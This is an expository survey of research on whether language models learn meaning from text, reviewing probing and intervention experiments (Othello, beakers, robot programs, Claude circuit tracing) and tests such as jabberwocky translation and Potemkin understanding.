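Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what a model can do. Suppose a model has worked out from text alone that poodles are dogs and that ropes can tie things together. People who believe in conceptual roles will say it has learned part of what "poodle" and "rope" mean. Bender and Koller will say it has learned a reflection of meaning, which they agree can be very useful. Borchmann will care only about whether the model uses the words well. They define "meaning" and "understand" differently, so they could not resolve their disagreement by experimenting on the model.

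Bender and Koller discuss a possible counterexample to their claim that meaning can't be learned from text alone. Some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to compare. If these programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That might be true, but if critics decide that a task doesn't require understanding whenever a model succeeds at it, the claim that models don't understand no longer predicts any failure.

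In its original form, the claim predicts that a model trained only on text will be unable to give useful advice about a new device or an unfamiliar emergency, and that one trained only on code will be unable to work out what a new program does. A fair test needs problems whose answers are not in the training text, and a model that has never learned from images, human ratings or the results of running programs. The second requirement excludes the leading assistants of 2026.

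In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues reviewed the philosophical arguments a year after GPT-3's release. They found it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not. The description of language models as stochastic parrots includes the claim that no model of the world lies behind their text. Researchers can investigate this claim without first agreeing on what understanding is. If it is true, a search of a language model's internal activations should find nothing that tracks the things the text is about.

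## What language models represent inside

As a language model processes a text, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Suppose that in a story you take a key out of a chest that held nothing else. If language models just stitch words together, the activations should record the words but not whether the chest is now empty. Researchers test this by trying to read such facts from the activations, and by changing the activations to see whether the model's next words change accordingly.

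### Words as directions

A language model represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Two numbers can give the position of a point on a map, and a list of 512 numbers can likewise give the position of a point in a space with 512 dimensions. The vector for "bat" starts out the same in every sentence, and each layer of the network then adds information from the surrounding words.

Many researchers suppose that a model represents a property as a direction in this space. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of furriness. If a model has a direction for furriness, the vectors for texts about cats will lie further along it than the vectors for texts about bridges. If directions can overlap slightly, a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, so a model may represent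 more properties than the space has dimensions.

The overlap makes the directions hard to find. To find them, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few directions chosen from a very large set. They call these directions features. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to pictures of it, and to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". The feature was strongly active only when the input referred to or showed the bridge.

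### Why a probe is not enough

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a chest is empty, the simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The probe's answer is yes if the score is positive. Here x₁ to x_d are the activations for one token. Researchers run the language model on many texts, label each text with the right answer, and adjust the weights w and the constant b until the scores match the labels. The language model doesn't change. If the probe then gives the right answers for new texts, the activations contain information about the property.

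Probe results can overstate what a network represents. Even if a network stored only a copy of the story, a powerful enough probe could use that copy to compute that the chest is empty. Researchers therefore prefer weak probes and check how well the same kind of probe does on an untrained network. A probe can also detect something that merely tends to accompany the property, so one meant to detect politicians may instead detect political subject matter.

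Even if the probe has found the right property, the model may make no use of it. Steam is good evidence that a kettle is boiling, but blowing the steam away does not cool the water. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene. They might replace a vector x with

x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction for "empty" and α sets how far to push. Then they let the network finish its computation. If the model stops writing sentences in which somebody takes an apple out of the chest, the direction affects what it writes.

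Anthropic's researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked Claude what its physical form was, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature clearly affects the output, but setting it that high puts the network in a state that ordinary text would hardly ever produce. An experiment is more convincing when researchers change a single fact and predict which new output should follow.

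Beckmann and Queloz use evidence of this sort to distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding is having a single representation for something that turns up in many forms, as the bridge does.
- State-of-the-world understanding is linking such representations into facts and, in its more advanced form, updating them as the situation changes.
- Principled understanding is having one compact procedure that covers many cases, instead of memorizing each case.

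They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, which is not how Bender and Koller define it.

### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, offered their experiments as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. They studied BART and T5. Unlike GPT-3's vectors, these models' vectors for an early word in the input can reflect what happens later in the text.

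One set of texts described beakers of colored liquid. Each text began by listing the contents of every beaker ("the first beaker has 2 green" and so on), then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained the models further on these texts, then froze the models and trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the vectors for the words that had described its initial contents.

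With T5, the probe was right about 75.5% of the beakers. Guessing that nothing had changed would have been right for 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network was right for 64.9%, so training the language model added only about 11 percentage points. The difference is clearer when every beaker in a text has to be right. The probe achieved this in 14.3% of texts, compared with 0.4% for the untrained network. In texts from a simple adventure game with chests, keys and doors, it got every fact right 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the untrained network.

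The researchers then wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and the other with an instruction that emptied the second. They intervened on the model's activations for the first text, replacing the part that described the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. No text had produced this combination, but it should represent both beakers as empty. A model that tracks the beakers should then avoid instructions that use either one.

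With the mixed activations, 75% of the next instructions T5 generated could be carried out with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% with the activations for each text alone. BART improved by a similar amount.

Both texts described the second beaker in the same words, so a stored copy of those words can't explain the change. The activations might still have recorded only that someone had just drained the beaker, not that it was empty, which would be a cruder form of tracking. Li, Nye and Andreas stress how simple these situations are compared with Bender and Koller's coconut catapult.

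### A board the model never saw

Board games allow a stricter test because researchers know the exact position after every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current color.

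In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the model got neither the rules nor a picture of the board. In new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

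They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A more powerful, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe was not simply working out the board by itself.

The interventions changed the model's activations until the probe gave a different state for one square. If the model used this board to choose its moves, it should then favor moves that were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model's top choices averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, so the model couldn't have memorized what to do there.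 The average in those cases was 0.06 errors, down from 2.59.

The linear probes did poorly because researchers had trained them to detect the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc's label therefore changes with every move, and a linear probe for "black" fails because it would need different rules for odd and even moves. Linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly.

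Adding a vector was enough to change the color of a disc, and it reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. So when a probe fails to find information, the model may still represent it in a form nobody thought to look for.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report accuracies of up to 99% and very similar board representations across the models, so the result doesn't depend on one small network.

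This is the state-of-the-world kind of understanding, and the evidence for it is strong. But Othello is an unusually easy world to learn from text. The moves determine the board completely, the game records are accurate and complete, and the researchers could generate as many games as they wanted. Nothing connects the model's 64 squares to a physical board, either. The model would have learned the same thing from any other game with the same structure, which is the problem Harnad illustrated with the Chinese dictionary.

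### What a robot program does

Bender and Koller proposed a test in which a model learns from Java code alone and then has to give a program's output. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran a related but easier test. Their programs steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with five commands, such as "move" and "turnRight". Each of the 500,000 training texts gave five starting grids and the grid that resulted from each, followed by a program that produced those results. The texts never showed the robot's position partway through a program.

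After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. For the first half of training it mostly babbled, and at one point it answered every request with nine copies of "pickMarker". In the next quarter its programs became varied and began to look like those in the training text, but by the end of that quarter only 25% were correct. Nearly all the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter. Larger models also learn the form of English well before its meaning.

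Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step. They recognized that the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and that the probes themselves might have learned what the commands do. To check this, they kept the activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped the meanings of "turnLeft" and "turnRight", and in another they reassigned all five commands. They then trained new probes to read where the robot would have been under the new meanings. If the activations were just a list of commands, the new probes should have done equally well.

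| Meanings the probe had to learn | Linear probe | Small nonlinear probe | Larger nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real meanings | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five commands reassigned | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

The probes were more accurate with the real meanings every time, so the activations fit those meanings better. But the larger probe was right 76% of the time about a robot that obeyed the wrong commands, so most of its accuracy is weak evidence of what the language model had learned. The evidence is the difference in accuracy between the real and wrong meanings, which was 6 percentage points for the larger probe and 10 for the linear one. The experiment also did not change the language model's activations, so it shows that they contain information about the robot, but not that the model uses it to write programs.

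Jin and Rinard's training text contained the results of running programs, which Bender and Koller's Java test excludes. Bender and Koller thought a model would need to be equipped to interpret such results. Jin and Rinard's model was not, but it still learned something about the commands just by predicting the next token.

### One rule for many sums

A model that tracks a board or a robot might rely on thousands of special cases. Beckmann and Queloz's best example of principled understanding is a tiny transformer that Nanda and others trained on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

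The researchers worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summing over five values of k

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because every cosine is then 1. Only the correct answer gives a cosine close to 1 for all five values of k. A single value of k would not separate the candidates well. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the correct answer 13 scores 1, and 12 and 14 both score 0.998. With k = 40, 12 and 14 would score −0.61, but some answers further from 13 would score close to 1.

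The circular arithmetic handles the wrapping without a separate step. This is a real procedure that also works for sums missing from the training data. However, the network was trained only on this task, and it switched from memorizing to calculating only when the training penalized large parameters, which favors compact solutions.

### Tracing an answer in Claude

Large models are harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, many of which a person can interpret, and traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they tested their findings by intervening in the original model.

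Researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In a trace of its computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. This suggests that Claude had not just memorized "Austin" as a word that goes with Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

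The sentence doesn't mention California or Sacramento. Replacing Texas with California inside the model changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that Claude had linked two facts. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, alongside the two steps. When they swapped in places that were not American states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, so the mechanism may fit familiar cases best.

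In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), asking a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. Those features triggered one for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A table of which words follow which would have separate entries for Chinese and English, because the two languages have hardly any words in common. The shared features are what Beckmann and Queloz mean by conceptual understanding.

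The researchers also tested whether a model that writes one token at a time represents words it will write later. They gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit", and when they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They found planned words in only about half the poems, possibly because the method missed some.

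Anthropic also traced one way that fluent falsehoods arise. By default, certain features in Claude lead it to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this reply. When researchers activated those features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, Claude consistently claimed that he played chess. The same suppression can happen without any intervention if Claude recognizes a name but has no facts to go with it, and Claude then invents some.

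These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, and the interventions support this, but the cases don't show how often Claude relies on those mechanisms.

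### Many mechanisms at once

Researchers find several mechanisms for most tasks they study. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the sum while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. It learned that explanation from what people write, so its account is poor evidence of how it does arithmetic.

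The Othello model is also less tidy than the board experiments suggest. Beckmann and Queloz describe later work that found narrow rules in the model, such as one that updates certain squares only if someone has just played A4 and particular neighboring squares are occupied. Other parts track how far the game has gone and favor moves that are common near the end. Nanda and colleagues noticed that in the second half of a game, the legal moves often became readable in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model can't have computed those moves from the complete board. Yet when they altered the model's representation of the board in late positions, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

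Beckmann and Queloz describe the inside of a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They compare the model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Other mechanisms can override one that works correctly. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a part of the network that processed the form of an argument correctly, but parts that respond to how believable the statements are could overwhelm it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

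GPT-3's story about the grape juice may have gone wrong in a similar way. The model could have represented grape juice as harmless and still written "You are now dead", if the pattern of a poisoning story had a stronger influence on the next word. This is only a possibility, because nobody has published a trace of how GPT-3 produced that sentence. Still, a silly continuation doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant knowledge.

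People also take shortcuts, but they can notice when a shortcut has given a wrong answer and go back to a principle. Beckmann and Queloz doubt that models do this reliably. They argue that even a long run of correct answers doesn't show whether a model used a sound principle or a collection of shortcuts that happened to work. The difference is likely to appear in unusual cases, where the shortcuts and the principle give different answers.

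Some of the structure researchers find may also have no effect on the model's output. In the Othello model, Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighboring squares lie close together, so that a plot of them looks like the board. They did not test whether the model relies on this layout. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of this pattern in a network with random parameters, so part of it may come from the method used to find it.

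### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

A model's activations may indicate that a story contradicts itself even when the model's answers don't. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) compared activations with answers on 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of human readers. The stories in each pair are identical except for a passage in the middle. In one version of the title story, this passage establishes that Mary is a strict vegetarian. She later orders a cheeseburger in both versions.

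The researchers trained linear probes to tell incoherent versions from coherent ones. They read the activations once at the end of the sentence with the cheeseburger and once at the end of the story. They also asked each model to rate the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, using 30 variations in wording and layout. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the contradiction | Probe accuracy at the end | Mean rating, coherent stories | Mean rating, incoherent stories |
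|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.2 | 5.0 |

A probe of Qwen2.5 7B's activations at the contradiction distinguished the two kinds of story 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the model's ratings of them hardly differed. All six models also assigned a lower probability to the contradictory sentence than to the same sentence in the coherent story. Asking for true or false instead of a rating didn't help.

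Written reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem either. Qwen3 8B sometimes flagged harmless details as odd, such as a character doing other exercise before and after going for walks.

The comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled examples and the researchers chose where they looked. A model that rates a story has to find the contradiction and weigh its importance without that help. The probes may also have detected surprise. A vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger is unexpected, but so is the twist in a good detective story, and de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their stories can't separate surprise from incoherence. They also didn't test whether changing the activations changes the ratings. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction lowered a model's rating of a coherent story, that would be evidence that the model uses this information when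 it rates stories.

The drop in accuracy by the end of the story suggests that the ratings may be poor partly because the signal fades as the model reads on. Alternatively, the signal may remain at the earlier token, where the model could still look it up but a probe at the end would miss it. Llama 3.1 70B kept a relatively clear signal to the end and gave the best ratings, but Qwen2.5 72B kept an equally clear signal and made much less use of it in its ratings.

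The models were better at detecting a clash with the setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than a clash with a character's habits. Detecting the first takes only general knowledge of restaurants, while detecting the second requires information about Mary from earlier in the story. Human readers in the original study took about equally long to read both kinds of sentence, though the study was not designed to compare them. The models' uneven results fit the suspicion that their representations are most reliable when a story resembles text that was common in their training data.

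A model can also write odd text while solving a problem correctly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers but not clear explanations. The model's written working often mixed languages and was hard to read, and a reader might have taken some of it for word salad. Yet its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. When DeepSeek later rewarded a related model for keeping to one language, its working became easier to read but its performance fell slightly.

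## Tests that separate grammar from meaning

Researchers can test form and meaning separately because either can occur without the other. GPT-3 wrote polished sentences that made no sense, and R1-Zero's written reasoning often looked like nonsense but led to correct answers. One kind of test keeps a sentence's grammar and changes whether it makes sense. If a model responds differently to the two versions, its response must depend on something besides grammar. Another kind damages the form of a sensible text to see whether a model still recovers the meaning.

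In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) called the two abilities formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people intend. A stranger who gives directions in flawless English to a station he has never seen has formal competence, but his directions are unlikely to be right.

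In people, formal and functional competence rely on different brain mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. They can have trouble with the forms of language and still compose music or solve logic puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional tasks.

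This division doesn't exactly match the one between grammar and meaning, because *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts word meanings as part of formal competence. Knowing that a laptop is a kind of computer is then part of knowing English, while working out whether a laptop will survive a fall into a bath takes functional competence. Bender and Koller place even the meaning of "laptop" outside form, so a model with complete formal competence in the 2025 paper's sense would already have learned something that they think text alone can't teach.

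### Laptops that buy teachers

"The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" have the same words and grammar, but only the first describes something that can happen. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) used such pairs in *Event knowledge in large language models* to test five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), that had learned only to predict words. A model passed a pair if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability. The test had 1,215 pairs, counting active and passive versions separately. In some, the less plausible sentence described an event that was unlikely but possible, such as "The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy".

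The models almost always preferred a possible event to an impossible one. They preferred likely events to unlikely ones less consistently, though still better than chance. The rule that objects don't buy things is enough to decide a huge number of pairs like the one about the laptop, and it helps to predict a great deal of text. No rule that broad covers the pair about the nanny and the boy, where a reader has to know what nannies do and guess how old each person is.

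Text can also mislead a model about which events are likely. Kauf and colleagues point out that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, a boy tutoring his nanny makes a better story than a nanny helping a boy with his homework, though it happens less often. GPT-3 made a similar mistake in its story about the grape juice, since people do sometimes die from what they drink, but not from a teaspoon of grape juice.

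The models' preferences carried over well from active to passive sentences, but less well when near-synonyms replaced the words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". If the probabilities reflected only the event, neither change should matter much. Some of the inconsistency comes from the method, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. The models also made some of their errors on pairs that people found ambiguous.

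The Two Word Test by Nicholas Riccardi and Rutvik Desai, which Acharjee, Aich and Ali (2025) describe in *Does Language Model Understand Language?*, removes nearly all grammar. It uses 1,768 noun pairs, some meaningful ("baby boy") and some not ("goat sky"). GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did poorly even when they only had to choose between "sensible" and "nonsense". GPT-4 did much better but was still well behind people. A reader could object that "goat sky" might make sense as the name of a constellation. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), language models write contexts that might similarly give artificial nonsense sentences a sense.

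### Answers that follow the pattern of the question

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a language model answered "France" to the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They gave the question the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" They suspected that models learn to associate such a sequence with a topic, in this case geography, and answer based on that association.

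To test this, they further trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples about places, people, organizations and creative works, in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, and then altered the prompts. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the answer it had learned in training, even where that answer no longer fit the altered prompt. The questions about Paris only illustrate the alterations, since the real prompts were statements with the final name missing.

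| Prompt | Illustration | Pattern learned for this kind of fact | Pattern learned for another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| New sentence structure, same meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

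With the learned pattern, replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference. When random words replaced them, the model gave the learned answer only 13% of the time, and the two smaller models did so 22% and 24% of the time. The striking reply to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" was therefore unusual in this experiment. People might also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", assuming the speaker had chosen the wrong word.

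The result for opposites is better evidence that grammar was overriding meaning than the fall from 94% to 40%, because the model relied on the grammatical pattern so heavily that it ignored words that should have changed its answer. In the test that produced the fall, the training statements linked their two names in deliberately neutral terms, such as a "fundamental association". Apart from the first name, the pattern was the only clue to whether the missing name was a country, a genre or a religion, so a sensible learner would have used it too.

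Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on standard tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. When the prompt used synonyms, GPT-4o got 69% right for patterns that counted as familiar and 36% for the others. They call the result speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on those patterns. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had succeeded with its original wording, so part of the gap comes from how they sorted the patterns. They did not test reasoning models.

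### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't rhyme when asked to use it. The model then recognized that they didn't rhyme. The paper names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, fake villages that supposedly consisted only of painted fronts.

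They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly in the same way. To make this exact, they describe a person's or model's interpretation of a concept as a function f. It gives 1 for each string that the person or model accepts as valid and 0 for each other string. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every way in which people interpret the concept,

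f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question on a test of that concept correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere. An exam that reliably measures people's understanding can therefore be unreliable for the model.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required a new example and 40% of those that required editing one. When classifying examples, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

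In another test, each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later classified its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time but failed about as many of the main tasks as the other models, so a model can be consistent and still apply a concept wrongly.

The argument depends on people differing from models in how well they apply concepts they can define, and Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that a competent person would not make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be better evidence, since plenty of readers can define a sonnet but would struggle to write one. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report a similar gap in people in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, but they often mistook numbers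 such as 798 for odd ones. Many also left out triangles with three unequal sides when asked to pick out triangles.

These people understood what "even" means. They knew a correct rule but also had a rough sense of what even numbers look like, and they sometimes relied on that instead. Something similar may happen in language models, where several mechanisms compete to determine the next word. Even so, the models' failure rates are high for such familiar concepts, though they date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer models may do better.

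### Recovering sense from invented words

The 2001 computer game *The Gostak* takes its name from Andrew Ingraham's sentence "The gostak distims the doshes." Nearly all the game's content words are invented, and players work out what they mean by typing commands and reading the replies. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas found that language models without web access couldn't define the words at first, but began to get their meanings roughly right after playing for a while.

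They then disguised ordinary English in the same way. A program replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with random pronounceable strings, but kept the word order, words such as "the" and "with", punctuation, numerals and endings such as "-ed". "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". That sentence could mean almost anything by itself, but a model given the whole disguised paragraph translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

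One disguised passage was a sports report published the same day, so it could not have been in the training data. In the original, a player had 88 receptions for 884 yards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" and restored both nouns. The numbers probably suggested American football, which then helped with the other words. But where the writer had warned readers not to forget the player's "relative mediocrity" in earlier years, Gemini wrote "steady growth". The translation is fluent and on topic but reverses the writer's point. Grammar could not have prevented this error, because either word fits the sentence.

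Restoring a single real word can improve a model's translation a great deal. In another passage, someone asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the disguised version as a question about the flavoring MSG. When the researchers put back the word "Netherlands", o3 translated it as a question about Dutch smoked beef.

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) measured this ability on 150 passages. They had GPT-5.1 translate each passage and scored the translation's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Comparing each translation with a random original of the same genre gave a baseline average of 0.43.

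| How they disguised the passage | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Invented words for content words | 0.59 |
| "BLANK" for every content word | 0.59 |
| Invented words, most punctuation removed | 0.56 |
| Invented words, auxiliary verbs removed | 0.56 |
| Invented words, auxiliary verbs and prepositions removed | 0.50 |
| Invented words, capitals and numerals removed | 0.48 |

The translations were clearly closer to their own originals than to other texts, but most fell far short of the near-perfect examples. Scores in the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. Lupyan and Yang found that a translation with the right gist but wrong details could score about the same as one with the wrong gist but some correct details.

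The result for "BLANK" surprised the researchers, because the text no longer showed the model where the same word occurred twice. Small words such as "over" and "any" evidently narrow down what a text is about. Capitals and numerals do too, as the football report shows.

Memory of the originals explains only part of the model's success. It translated only one text in the main set almost perfectly, the opening of *Great Expectations*, which it had certainly seen. But in nine pairs of texts on matching topics, unpublished student essays averaged 0.61 and texts from the training data averaged 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

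Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that no parrot could do this, and their evidence counts against the view that the model merely reproduces familiar strings of words. Nobody had ever written "dwushed a ghanc zawk", so the model had to use something more abstract. The result is less decisive against Bender and Koller, who could reply that patterns of grammar are also form. According to Lupyan and Yang, base models can't do the task at all and only reasoning models do it well, so the task doesn't test what a model learns from predicting text alone.

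*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses a related task, in which models write a 20-sentence story in a modified version of English, such as one with new words in place of all the verbs. It presents the results as evidence that models work through meaning when they write such text.

People do much worse than the models on disguised passages, though better than one might expect. In an earlier experiment by Lupyan and a colleague, adults read a disguised children's story of about 600 words once. Afterward, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". None of the people who had not read the story chose it. People also use the sound or spelling of an invented word as a clue to its meaning. Many English words that begin with "gl-", such as "glitter" and "glow", have to do with light, and readers carry such associations over to new words. *Pseudowords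 as probes* (2026) finds little of this sensitivity in language models.

Shaib's models also inferred a sentence's topic from its grammar, but in that experiment this counted as a mistake. Lupyan and Yang's text had originally made sense, while Shaib's questions had no meaning to recover. The instructions also differed. Lupyan and Yang's prompt explained that nonsense words had replaced real ones and told the model not to give up on any of them. A model that is good at working out what strange words stand for may also be too quick to read meaning into a nonsensical question.

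### An illusion that human readers share

Readers can understand the words in a text and still miss that it is nonsense. For example, a story might say that Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple, and that the next morning she "again" ate an apple. The story is incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before, but the earlier mention of an apple makes this easy to overlook. Psychologists call this effect a coherence illusion.

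*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on Dutch stories of this kind from earlier experiments on human readers. One set of 144 stories had a single character, and another of 288 had two. The researchers scored the word after "again" by how little probability each model gave it, as the training loss does. In every version of Megan's story, she "again" eats an apple. The table describes these versions, from the one where the scored word was most probable to the one where it was least probable.

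| What Megan ate before | What she did not eat | Does "again" make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow apple | A green apple | Yes |
| A yellow apple | A green pear | Yes |
| A yellow pear | A green apple | No |
| A yellow pear | A green pear | No |

The models gave "apple" a lower probability in both incoherent versions than in the coherent ones, so their predictions reflected what Megan ate. But mentioning the apple she did not eat raised the word's probability. Eye-tracking data from human readers showed the same pattern. For the two models that the researchers compared with these data, people looked longer at words to which the models gave a lower probability.

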